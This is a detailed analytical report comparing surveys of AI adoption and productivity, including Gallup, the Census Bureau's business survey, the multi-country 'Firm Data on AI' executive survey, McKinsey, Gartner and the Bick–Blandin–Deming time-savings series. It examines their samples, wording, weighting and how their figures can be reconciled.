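Each employee in Gallup's survey rates both the supposed cause, their manager's support, and the supposed effect, AI's benefits at work. People who like their workplace may rate both their manager and the company's AI tools highly, and some people choose "strongly agree" more readily than others. Kemp's figures give some reason to suspect that such habits affect the results. Employees with supportive managers are 9.3 times as likely as others to strongly agree that AI has transformed work, and 7.8 times as likely to strongly agree that it gives them more chances to use their strengths. Good managers might improve both outcomes, but a habit of choosing the strongest answer would also raise both ratios.

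Makridis's comparison of the same workers over time answers part of this objection. A small link between AI use, strategy and engagement remains after controlling for any lasting tendency to be positive. However, the comparison cannot control for temporary moods. When a worker's trust in leadership rises by one standard deviation, that worker's engagement rises by about 0.42, and a good month at work could easily raise both.

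Averaging several coworkers' ratings of the same manager would be better, since one person's mood would then matter little. Researchers cannot do this with the Gallup panel because its data do not identify each person's employer. Until someone does it, frequency of use is the safer outcome to study, because people usually know whether they used AI this week, even if they can misjudge whether it has transformed their company.

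The "9.3 times" figure may also make the link look stronger than it is, because ratios can easily be large when few people in the comparison group give the answer in question. The percentages behind it are 33% and 4%, a gap of 29 points. Both are rounded, and the unrounded values could give any ratio from about 7 to nearly 10. For frequent use, the gap between employees with and without supportive managers is larger, at 34 points, but the ratio of 78% to 44% is only 1.8. With 44% in the comparison group, that ratio could not exceed 2.3 even if the other group reached 100%.

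The direction of the effect is also uncertain. A manager whose team already gets good results from AI has good reason to champion it. Employees who use AI every day may also have found ways to fit it into their systems, which colleagues who rarely use it have had less chance to do. Makridis acknowledges that comparing workers with themselves does not settle this, since engaged employees might seek out AI and employers might announce a strategy because adoption is already rising.

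Gallup has a commercial interest in concluding that managers matter. It sells management advice, and its explainer on AI and productivity ends by inviting leaders to contact it for help with "management practices". Makridis lists Gallup as an affiliation and used data that Gallup owns. None of this makes the figures wrong, and Makridis published the sharp drop in the engagement result along with several results too weak to support the theory. Gallup's interest is more apparent in how it words its conclusions. Kemp cautions readers against assuming that more uses cause larger gains, but relies on the same kind of evidence to write that manager support and attention to workflows "play a critical role in driving employees' decisions to use AI".

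## The Census Bureau's count of businesses using AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses directly about their AI use, while Gallup learns about employers only from their employees. In the Bureau's results from November 2026, 25% of US businesses with employees said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, about half of Gallup's 49%. The difference is mostly because the Bureau counts businesses and Gallup counts people.

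### Whom the Bureau asks

The 25% comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Each year the Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses and splits it into six panels. Every two weeks a different panel of about 200,000 receives the questionnaire, so each business gets it once every 12 weeks until the next sample replaces it. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the sample covers employers of every size in most industries but leaves out farms, railroads, religious organizations and government. Gallup's respondents can work for any organization, so they presumably include public school teachers and city clerks.

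The Census Bureau selects businesses by the employer identification number they use for taxes. A company with several numbers can therefore receive several questionnaires, according to the Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*.

Answering is voluntary, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10% for November 2025 to February 2026, when the Bureau added extra questions about AI. About 117,000 businesses still responded, so chance error in the national rate is small. The greater risk is that owners who like technology are more likely to fill in an online form, which would make the rate too high. The Bureau adjusts for differences in response by state, sector and size, but it can't adjust for owners' enthusiasm for technology.

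The size adjustment is also coarse, because it puts every business with 20 or more employees in one class. Larger firms seem more likely to respond. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board research note, reports that firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of US firms but gave 2.2% of the responses in late 2025. Even with no size adjustment, the extra responses from larger firms would raise the national rate by only about half a percentage point.

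### Two changes to the question

For most of 2026, the Census Bureau questionnaire asked whether a business had used AI "in any of its business functions" during a given two-week period. Businesses could answer yes, no or "do not know". About one in ten chose "do not know" at the end of 2025. The Bureau counts these businesses in the total when calculating the share that use AI, which lowers the published rate.

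Until November 2025, the Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It wanted to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, but the wording excluded more than that. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, an article from a company that sells corporate cards and expense software, quotes the Bureau's reasons for changing the question. Some respondents didn't think their business produced goods or services, so they assumed the question wasn't meant for them. Others answered no, then told interviewers about ways they were using AI.

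According to Allen's figures, the rate was just under 10% in September 2025 and 17.3% two months later, in the first survey with the new wording. Under the old wording, the rate had risen by about four points in a year, so real growth over two months can explain less than one point of the jump. The new wording mattered most in manufacturing, where the rate went from about 5% to 12%. Manufacturers had probably taken "producing goods" to mean work on the factory floor and left out AI use in their offices.

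The second change followed an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". The software developer Simon Willison reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that since 19 October the Bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", and has added a note that this was formerly called AI. The Bureau also gives new examples, including generative SI for marketing and coding.

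The change seems to have made little difference so far. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 24.6% for the last survey before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% for the first two after it. The panels that received those two surveys had reported 21.8% and 22.4% twelve weeks earlier. Their gains of about two and a half points are in line with the twelve-week gains of about two to three points in the preceding months.

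### Which businesses use AI

The share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 19.5% in early May 2026, and then more quickly to 25.0% by the start of November. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article on Goldman Sachs's analysis of the Census data, reports that adoption is 2.3 points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier. It also reports that 28.2% of businesses expect to be using AI in another six months, which suggests further growth.

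AI use varies widely by industry. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail. Lichtenberg puts AI use among computing and publishing firms above 60% by the end of the year. Industries rank in much the same order by workers' own use. Allen cites a survey of individuals in which 70% of information workers used generative AI for their jobs in late 2025, compared with 21% in hotels and restaurants. The Census rates for businesses in those industries were 37% and 8%.

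Size matters too. The table combines Allen's figures on the US economy with Willison's averages of six Census surveys up to early October 2026.

| Employees | Share of US firms | Share of US employment | Share of businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 27% | 21–24% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 8% | 28% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 10% | 34% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56% | 41% |

The smallest businesses, with one to four employees, are slightly more likely to use AI than those with five to nine. A three-person firm counts as using AI if its owner uses a chatbot, and the owner is probably also the person answering the survey.

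Businesses that report using AI often don't use it for much. When the Census Bureau asked extra questions last winter, 57% of them said they used it in three or fewer business functions, most commonly sales and marketing.

### Counting firms and counting employees

In a hypothetical group of ten firms, nine have 10 employees each and don't use AI, while the tenth has 110 employees and does. A survey that counts each firm once would correctly find that 10% have adopted AI, and a survey of all 200 employees would correctly find that 55% work for a firm that has adopted it.

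The two rates are linked by a simple formula:

share of employees at adopting firms = share of firms that have adopted × (average size of an adopting firm ÷ average size of all firms)

In the example, that is 10% × (110 ÷ 20) = 55%. The rates are equal only when adopters have the same average size as other businesses.

In the ten-firm example, Gallup's slip of calling 49% of employees "49% of U.S. organizations" would turn one adopting firm into five or six.

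The real economy is less extreme than the example, but it works the same way. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the same Census answers from last winter give an adoption rate of 18% when each firm counts once and 32% when firms count in proportion to their employees. The average adopter therefore had about 1.8 times as many employees as the average firm. Gallup's figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 was 38%, so weighting by employees accounts for about 14 of the 20 points between the Census and Gallup figures.

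If that ratio was the same in August 2026, when about 23% of businesses used AI, those businesses would have had roughly 41% of employees, still eight points below Gallup's figure.

### Why other estimates are higher still

Executives' answers to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty in November 2025 implied that 78% of the workforce was employed by firms using AI, a much higher figure than the Census Bureau's 18%. Allen thinks differences in the size of the firms surveyed explain a considerable share of the gap. But weighting the Census rate by employment raises it only to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points and suggests that firm size explains less than Allen thinks.

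The definition of AI probably explains more. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and image processing. When only text generation with large language models counts, the rate falls from 78% to 54%. A list may also remind people of uses they would not think of if asked a general question.

The results may also depend on who responds. An executive may know about AI projects that the person who opens the Census Bureau's email doesn't, but Allen notes that senior leaders may also feel pressure to say their firm uses AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms use AI.

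Some estimates use payment records instead of survey answers. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service as of September 2026. The figure evidently comes from Ramp's index, which stood at 55.9% that month according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an investor's guide to such estimates. But the index covers only businesses in Ramp's transaction data, so "all businesses" again changes the population being measured. Firms that choose a young financial technology company may well be keener on software than most. Payment records also miss free chatbots, while a single employee's subscription is enough to count a firm as an adopter.

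The highest figure comes from a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly uses AI. Benaich points out that 36% of the respondents work for organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

| Source | Rate | What it is a share of | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 25% | US businesses with employees | November 2026 |
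| Census Bureau, weighted by employees | 32% | Employment at those businesses | Winter 2025–26 |
| Gallup | 49% | US employees | August 2026 |
| Ramp | 55.9% | US businesses in Ramp's transaction data | September 2026 |
| Atlanta Fed | 78% | US employment, from executives' answers | November 2025 |
| McKinsey | Nearly 90% | Survey respondents in 97 countries | May–June 2026 |

The period a question covers also affects the answer. The Bureau asks businesses about the last two weeks, while Gallup asks employees whether their organization has implemented AI at all. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), which covers a separate Bureau survey of workers, reports that in March about 55% of workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. Three in ten of those had not used it in the past week, so about 39% of workers had.

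Employees also use tools their employer has not adopted. Last winter, 18% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in a business function, while 23% said that their workers used it for their tasks. Some businesses evidently know that their staff use chatbots but don't consider the business itself a user. The 23% excludes any use that staff hide from their employer. Allen doubts that such hidden use is still a major reason for the differences between surveys, because executives now report so much AI use themselves.

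### How far businesses lag

The share of businesses using AI remains far below the share of employees using it at work. In February 2026, 50% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and about 18% of businesses used it, a gap of 32 points. In August the figures were 53% and about 23%, a gap of 30 points. Over the same six months, the gap between the share of employees who used AI and the share who said their employer had adopted it fell from nine points to four.

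The second gap could close faster because large employers count for more in it, and AI use has grown quickly among them. By Willison's averages, the share of businesses with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from around 30% in February to 41% in October. These businesses employ more than half of the workforce, but even if all of them adopted AI, the Census rate would rise by less than a percentage point.

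The Bureau also asked the same businesses about both their own use of AI and their workers' use, which allows a more direct comparison. Weighted by number of employees, 32% of businesses used AI in a business function, while 41% had workers who used it for their tasks. The Bureau collected those answers between November and February, before most of the year's growth in business use.

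## A survey of nearly 6,000 executives on AI's effects

*Firm Data on AI* found that 69% of firms were using AI and that 89% of executives saw no effect of AI on labor productivity. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Unlike most of Gallup's respondents, these executives see their companies' sales and payroll figures.

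### How the survey reached executives

Yotzov and colleagues added their questions to four existing business surveys, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and, in Australia, Macquarie University. For the US and UK surveys, staff telephone a company, confirm they have reached the right executive, and invite that person to join an online panel. The executives receive no payment, which Yotzov and colleagues consider an advantage because paid online surveys of narrow groups can attract impostors. In research they cite, impostors made up as many as 80% of participants.

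The UK survey randomly samples firms with at least ten employees, so it excludes the very small businesses in the German survey. The three central bank surveys weight answers by each firm's number of employees, so the 89% is closer to a share of the workforce than a share of firms. The four-country average then weights each survey by its number of responses. About 2,500 responses came from Germany and about 1,000 from the US, so the average mostly reflects European firms.

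To check the quality of the data, Yotzov and colleagues compared years of sales and employment answers from the US and UK surveys with national statistics, and found that they rise and fall together. That check is weaker than it looks, because they first rescaled the answers to have the same average and spread as the national figures. Executives' forecasts of their own sales and employment growth also line up with what happened a year later, which is more convincing. But neither check involves AI, and a finance director can't look up AI's effect on sales in the company's accounts the way they can look up last year's sales.

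### What executives reported

Executives reported how AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee" over the past three years by choosing a large positive effect (more than 5%), a small positive effect, no effect, or a small or large negative effect. To calculate averages, Yotzov and colleagues counted large effects as 7.5% and small ones as 2.5%.

| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All four | US employees |
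|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% | – |
| No effect on sales per employee, past three years | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% | – |
| **Average effect, past three years** | | | | | | |
| Sales per employee | +0.24% | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.49% | +0.29% | +0.49% |
| Employment | −0.09% | −0.14% | +0.07% | +0.32% | 0.00% | +0.33% |
| **Average expected effect, next three years** | | | | | | |
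| Sales per employee | +2.25% | +1.86% | +0.87% | +0.92% | +1.44% | +0.92% |
| Employment | −1.19% | −1.36% | −0.06% | +0.05% | −0.68% | +0.45% |

An average gain of 0.29% over three years is about 0.1% a year. Firms that don't use AI lower this average because they have little to report. If every reported effect came from a firm that uses AI, about 16% of those firms noticed an effect, or about 12% in the US. UK firms in information and communications reported the largest gains, averaging 0.8%, while construction firms reported none.

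In the abstract of the paper's February version, Yotzov and colleagues write that over 80% of firms reported no impact "on either employment or productivity". In the March revision, they put the figure at nine in ten. Both figures could come from the same results. If 90% of firms report no effect on employment and 89% report none on productivity, between 79% and 89% must report no effect on either.

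The executives use AI at work for about 1.5 hours a week on average, or 1.7 in the US. In a typical week, 28% don't use it, 41% use it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer. US employees average about 1.8 hours, including those who don't use it, so the executives aren't unusually inexperienced with AI.

### What executives expect

The same executives expect AI to raise sales per employee by 1.4% over the next three years, about five times the gain they reported for the past three. US executives expect 2.25%, more than nine times their reported gain. But 60% of executives predict no effect on productivity, while 25% predict a small gain and 12% a large one, so the last group accounts for more than half of the average expected gain.

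The executives also expect AI to reduce employment by 0.7%, which Yotzov and colleagues equate to about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. The US and UK account for almost all of the expected fall. UK firms that expect cuts think about two-thirds will come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more existing employees leaving.

In early 2025, UK executives expected a productivity gain of 1.5% and a fall in employment of 0.8%. By the following winter, they expected a gain of 1.9% and a fall of 1.4%. Because the forecasts changed this much in less than a year, they are better evidence of executives' current mood than of the economy in 2028.

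### What US employees said about their employers

In December 2025, Yotzov and colleagues separately asked about 3,000 US employees the same questions about AI's effects. On average, employees said AI had raised their employer's sales per worker by 0.49% over three years. That is twice the US executives' 0.24%, but still a very small gain.

This comparison suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between workers and executives comes from asking them different questions. Gallup asks employees about their own productivity. When employees are asked about their employer's sales per worker instead, their average answer is close to the executives'. An average of about 0.49% would result if one employee in five reported a small gain and everyone else reported no effect. But few employees know their company's sales per worker, so many were probably guessing.

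The two groups differ more about the future. Employees expect a smaller productivity gain than US executives do, 0.9% against 2.25%. They also expect AI to raise employment at their employer by 0.45%, while US executives forecast a 1.2% fall.

### What "no effect" can mean

Some executives who report no effect are surely right. AI may have changed nothing at their firm, or saved time that nobody used. But an executive could also report no effect when AI has produced any of several kinds of real gain.

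Sales per employee doesn't account for the number of hours people work. If AI lets a team finish its work at four instead of five and everyone goes home, output per hour rises while sales per employee stays the same. The measure also leaves out quality improvements that don't lead customers to buy more.

Small gains are also hard to notice. At a firm with 100 employees and annual sales of $20 million, a 1% gain from AI would add $200,000 in sales, and the loss of one medium-sized customer could hide it. An executive who suspects a gain of 0.5% also has to choose between "no effect" and an answer that covers anything up to 5%, and may well round down. If every executive who answered "no effect" had overlooked a gain of 0.5%, the true average would be about 0.7% instead of 0.29%.

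The three-year period is another difficulty because it starts around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, before most firms had any generative AI to use. In the UK, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% during 2025 alone. Executives could read the question as asking how productivity now compares with three years ago, or as asking for the average gain over the whole period. If a firm adopted AI nine months before the survey and has been 2% more productive ever since, the first reading gives a 2% gain and the second gives 0.5%.

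Executives, like workers, have to guess what would have happened without AI. They have better data on sales and headcount, but both change for many reasons over three years. Executives could overestimate or underestimate AI's effect. One who approved an expensive AI project, for example, may credit it with growth that would have happened anyway.

Gallup's February figures imply that at least 27% of US employees worked in an AI-adopting organization and felt more productive. If each of them produced 1% more and their employers sold all the extra output, sales per employee would rise by about 0.27% nationally, close to the 0.24% that US executives reported three months earlier. If each produced 10% more, sales per employee would rise by 2.7%, and far more than 9% of executives should have noticed an effect. The two surveys are compatible if workers' gains are small, or if they are larger but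 mostly don't increase sales.

### McKinsey's survey of profits

McKinsey asks about profit instead of sales in its annual report on AI, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026). Among respondents, 37% attribute at least some of their organization's operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025. Only 6% attribute at least 5% of that profit to AI and also describe the technology's value as significant.

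McKinsey collected 1,719 responses online from 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026. It weighted them by each country's share of the world economy, but this does not correct for the kinds of company that take part. The 37% is a share of respondents rather than companies, so two colleagues at the same firm would count twice. The report does not include the exact wording of the profit question.

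More respondents see an effect in McKinsey's survey than in *Firm Data on AI*, partly because profit is a more sensitive measure. If AI allows a company with sales of $100 million and an operating profit of $10 million to cancel a $500,000 contract with a translation agency, its operating profit rises by 5% but its sales per employee do not change. Executives there could truthfully report a large effect on profit to McKinsey and no effect on productivity to the Bank of England. McKinsey's survey also took place about six months later and includes many large companies.

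In the same survey, 80% of respondents who use AI at work said it had improved their own productivity. About 72% of those who answered this question were top executives or senior managers, and only 13% were individual contributors. The share reporting a personal gain was similar at every level, between 76% and 81%. Loran (2026), *80% of employees feel more productive from AI*, a Fortune opinion article by a business adviser, adds in its full headline that only 37% of companies see it in profit, which misleadingly makes the gap sound like a disagreement between staff and management.

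Many of these mostly senior people therefore say both that AI helps them and that it has not raised their company's profit. Finding this gap within one group is stronger evidence than comparing two separate polls, because differences between the samples cannot explain it. But McKinsey's question, like Gallup's, does not measure how large the personal gain is, and a chief executive who saves an hour a week has no reason to expect a visible change in profit.

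Loran concludes that nearly two in three organizations have gained none of the value their employees feel. But Tinkoff and colleagues report that even respondents who see no effect on company-wide profit describe savings or extra revenue in particular departments. Among respondents whose organization uses AI in supply chain management, about four in ten say it cut costs there. Such savings can be too small to affect the company's total profit, or the cost of the AI tools can cancel them out. One in five respondents says operating costs have led their organization to limit its use of AI.

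Of the 92 respondents who reported large profits from AI, nearly three-quarters say their organization has fundamentally redesigned workflows because of it, compared with a quarter of other respondents. This fits Gallup's explanation for why so few employees say AI has transformed their organization, but it has the same weakness. The group is small, the same people reported on both workflows and profits, and successful companies may simply have more money to spend on reorganizing.

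McKinsey's results are another reason to be cautious about executives' forecasts. In 2025, 32% of its respondents whose organizations used AI expected the technology to shrink their workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14% said it had done so. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern. Even so, the share expecting cuts in the coming year has risen to 39%.

### Gartner's 3%

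Gartner, a research and consulting company, presented a much lower number in October 2026 at a conference for human resources managers in Orlando. Just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity and savings goals, according to the headline on the technology site TechRadar (Moore, 2026). The headline of Kelly's *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point* (2026), in ITPro, goes further, saying just 3% of companies have recorded cost savings with AI.

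The finding seems to be narrower than either headline. *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports Gartner's finding that 97% of organizations cannot achieve their "desired cost savings through productivity alone". The 97% would include a company that hoped to save 20% and saved 10%, as well as one that met its target partly by canceling software subscriptions. The remaining 3% therefore depends on how ambitious companies' targets were. Gartner also found that about three-quarters of board members expect AI to deliver productivity and cost savings.

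TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) gives neither the sample nor the survey question behind the 3%. It mentions a survey of 297 chief human resources officers, but only for a different result, that 78% of them see no agreement among their leaders about where AI creates value. If the 3% came from the same officers, it would represent about nine people. Without these details, the figure is weak evidence compared with the other surveys.

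TechSpot also cites a January survey by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, in which 56% of 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries had seen neither lower costs nor higher revenue from AI. That result is much closer to McKinsey's than to Gartner's. Like McKinsey, PwC asked whether there had been any benefit, rather than whether the company had reached a target.

McKinsey and Gartner sell advice to the kinds of company they survey, and both recommend changes that consultants can help with. McKinsey concludes that companies should redesign their workflows, and Gartner that they should help managers redesign work. This is a reason to see the full questions and samples before relying on their percentages. The central banks behind three of the surveys in *Firm Data on AI* don't sell such advice, and Yotzov and colleagues published screenshots of their questions.

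### The claim that 95% of organizations see no profit

Gallup's global report repeats the even more discouraging statistic that 95% of organizations see no measurable profit from AI. News stories usually attribute it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and often shorten it to "95% of AI pilots fail". Makridis corrects this account in a footnote, tracing the number to a 2025 report by Challapally and colleagues for Project NANDA, an MIT initiative.

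That report drew on three kinds of evidence:

- a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects
- interviews with representatives of 52 organizations
- a survey of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences

None of these is a random sample of organizations. Companies disclose projects for their own reasons, and leaders who attend industry conferences are not typical of all leaders. Makridis writes that Challapally and colleagues warn that their success rates give only a general direction, because the rates come from interviews instead of audited accounts and because organizations define success differently.

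The sample is also small. If the 95% refers to the 52 organizations in the interviews, about three of them reported a measurable return. Even if those 52 had been a random sample, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 1% to 16%.

The 95% figure describes organizations that reported no measurable return from their generative AI projects, which presumably includes organizations that never measured the return. Many organizations may not measure it. In McKinsey's survey, respondents with large profits from AI are twice as likely as others to say their organization has a defined process for measuring AI's impact, so at most about half of the others can have one. TechSpot interprets the finding to mean that 95% of AI implementations "don't increase profits", but a project can increase profits without anyone calculating by how much.

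Makridis still takes seriously the report's finding that many of the projects never got from a trial to everyday use. This fits the view that companies need to change how they work before they can benefit from AI. The report is useful evidence about how AI projects stall, but it cannot establish what share of all organizations profit from AI.

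## How many working hours Americans say AI saves

Gallup asks workers whether AI makes them more productive, but not by how much. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey Americans every quarter and ask those who used generative AI for their job in the past week how much longer the same work would have taken without it. In May 2026, the reported savings added up to 2.2% of all hours worked, counting people who did not use AI as saving no time.

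### The sample and the question

The question is part of the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 that began in 2020. The economists added questions about generative AI in August 2024 and the one about saved time that November. According to Bick and colleagues, about 5,000 people respond each quarter, roughly 3,500 of whom have jobs.

The survey company Qualtrics supplies the respondents from an opt-in panel of about 15 million people whom it recruits online, whereas Gallup recruits its panel randomly. The economists pay $5.50 for each completed survey, and the respondent receives between 30% and 50% of that. Bick and colleagues try to compensate for the opt-in panel by weighting the answers to match the government's Current Population Survey, and they include occupation in the weights, which Gallup does not. Their results for earnings, job tenure and working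 from home, which they did not weight for, are close to the government's. Their figure for ChatGPT use also agrees with a survey that recruited people at randomly chosen addresses. These checks make it less likely that technology enthusiasts are overrepresented in the sample, but they don't test whether people report their saved hours accurately.

Respondents first report how many hours they worked last week. The economists then ask them to imagine that week without generative AI and say how many more hours they would have needed to get the same amount done. The answers range from "less than 1 hour" to "more than 4 hours". For an international version of the survey, *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calculates averages by counting the lowest answer as zero hours and the highest as five.

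In the November 2024 survey, a third of the people who had used AI that week said it saved them an hour or less. About a quarter said two hours, a fifth said three, and another fifth said four or more. These figures come from *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), a blog post by the three economists for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

### Savings since early 2025

The same bank's public database, FRED, has the full series in a table by Bick, Blandin and Deming called *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. FRED dates each quarter by its first day, so the May survey result appears under 1 April 2026.

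| Quarter | Survey month | Share of all work hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | February | 1.62% |
| Q2 2025 | May | 1.81% |
| Q3 2025 | August | 1.75% |
| Q4 2025 | November | 2.00% |
| Q1 2026 | February | 2.16% |
| Q2 2026 | May | 2.17% |

The table also has a figure of 1.41% for the last quarter of 2024. The economists later changed the order of their questions and revised their 2024 results, so early 2025 is a safer starting point. Savings have grown by about a third since early 2025, but hardly at all between the last two surveys. With 3,500 workers per quarter, a change of a tenth of a percentage point could easily be chance.

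*Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of workers said they used generative AI for their job in May 2026, up from 40.7% six months earlier. AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2% had used it in the week before the survey. Only this smaller group answered the question about saved time, so it is the right base for calculating time saved per user.

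Dividing 2.17% by 39.2% gives savings of about 5.5% of hours per user, compared with 5.4% in November 2024. Nearly all of the growth in the national total has therefore come from more people using AI rather than from each user saving more. This is surprising because AI improved a great deal in those 18 months. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, from early 2026, describes models that complete hours-long tasks with little supervision.

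New users may be holding down the average time saved. Bick and colleagues find that workers who were already using generative AI six months earlier now use it for 0.4 more of their tasks than newer users in similar jobs. If experienced users save more time each year while beginners keep joining, the average can stay flat.

The survey could also miss growth in time saved if that growth has been mostly among people who already choose the top answer, "more than 4 hours". A programmer who saves two full days a week has to choose the same answer as someone who saves four and a half hours.

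### Differences between jobs

Savings are highest where people use AI most, as the November 2024 results in the St. Louis Fed's post show.

| Group of workers | Share of hours spent using generative AI | Share of hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical occupations | nearly 12% | 2.5% |
| Personal service occupations | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Information services industry | 14.0% | 2.6% |
| Leisure, accommodation and other services | 2.3% | 0.6% |

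Time savings don't rise in proportion to use, however. Workers in information services saved about 11 minutes per hour of AI use, compared with about 16 minutes in leisure and accommodation. People who use AI all day probably use it for some tasks where it helps less, and the cap on the highest answer affects them most.

Managers' time savings grew from 2.5% of working hours in late 2024 to 3.5% in early 2026, according to Bick and colleagues. That is almost an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, well above the national average, and it fits Gallup's finding that leaders rate AI's effect on their productivity most highly. Figures for single occupations are noisy. In business and financial occupations, savings fell from 2.0% to 1.5% in one quarter, then rose to 1.8% in the next. Because of this noise, Poleg averages three quarters at a time when charting the series for 20 industries.

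Few people use AI in some desk jobs. Only about 8% of receptionists and information clerks do, although Bick and colleagues predicted 54% based on a widely used rating of which jobs AI could help. They suggest that confidentiality rules, standardized procedures and a lack of incentives keep use low in clerical jobs. If they are right, the national figure could rise considerably without any improvement in the technology.

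### From hours saved to output per hour

A saving of 2.2% in a 40-hour week is about 53 minutes per worker. Averaged over only the people who used AI that week, the saving is a little over two hours each.

The economists divide the hours saved by the hours people actually worked. Someone who worked 40 hours but would have needed 42 without AI has saved 5%. That person did 42 hours' worth of work in 40, so output per hour is also 5% higher. By the same reasoning, time savings of 2.2% nationwide would mean 2.2% more output per hour, if people filled the saved time with equally valuable work.

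Many workers may not use the time they save to do more work. The St. Louis Fed acknowledges in its post that people may keep the time as leisure at work, particularly if their employer doesn't know about it. Those workers would be better off, but official statistics would still count the hours as worked, and productivity would not rise.

The three economists used a standard model of the economy, with data on hours and wages, to estimate that saving 1.4% of work hours in late 2024 raised productivity by 1.1%. The gain is smaller than the savings, presumably because output also depends on buildings and equipment, which AI does not increase.

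A gain of 1% or 2% may seem low beside experiments in which AI makes people a third faster. Bick and colleagues use a simple formula that explains the difference:

gain for the whole economy = sum over all tasks of (the task's share of all work × the share of workers who use AI for it × the gain when they do)

Suppose a task makes up 10% of all work, 40% of the people who do it use AI for it, and AI makes them 30% more productive. The economy gains 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.30, or 1.2%. Few tasks reach 40% use. In the survey, only about 3% of tasks have more than half of their workers using AI, and none has more than 70%.

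If AI assisted 6.3% of work hours and saved 2.2%, as the May 2026 figures indicate, each assisted hour saved about 21 minutes, a gain of roughly 35%. *Mind the Gap* lists eight experiments and similar studies with gains between 5% and 96%, averaging 31%. The agreement is encouraging, but many other results would also have fitted such a wide range. In the seven countries that *Mind the Gap* covers, respondents reported saving 36 minutes per hour of AI use, which Bick and colleagues also consider in line with the experiments. They add that researchers may choose to study jobs where AI seems most likely to help.

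### Beside Gallup's workers and the executives

These amounts give a rough idea of what Gallup's respondents may mean by a positive effect. In May, about 31% of all US employees worked in an AI-adopting organization and said AI had made them more productive. If they accounted for all the time saved, they each saved about 7% of their hours on average, or nearly three hours a week. Other people must have saved some of that time, so the typical gain behind a "somewhat positive" answer is probably smaller, though it would still be much more than a few minutes.

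The amounts are harder to reconcile with what executives reported. In the winter of 2025–26, US executives estimated that AI had raised sales per employee by 0.24% over three years. Workers in the November survey reported time savings of 2.0%, about eight times as much. If all the saved time had turned into sales, a typical firm would have gained 2%. Executives might have overlooked some of that gain, but nine in ten are unlikely to have noticed none of it. Either much of the saved time does not become sales, or workers overestimate how much time they save.

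### Do industries that save more time grow faster?

If the saved time is real and people use it productively, output per hour should be growing faster in industries where workers report saving more. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) looked for this pattern in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* by comparing each industry's time savings with how far its productivity growth had exceeded its pre-pandemic trend. According to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, productivity growth was 2.7 percentage points faster on average where time savings were one percentage point higher, with a correlation of 0.32.

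A correlation of 0.32 means that differences in time savings account for only about a tenth of the variation between industries (0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.10). The effect is also larger than the reported time savings can explain. Saving 1% of hours can raise output per hour by only about 1%, even if workers use all the saved time productively. The other 1.7 points must come from something else, such as better products, time savings that workers didn't report, or causes unrelated to AI.

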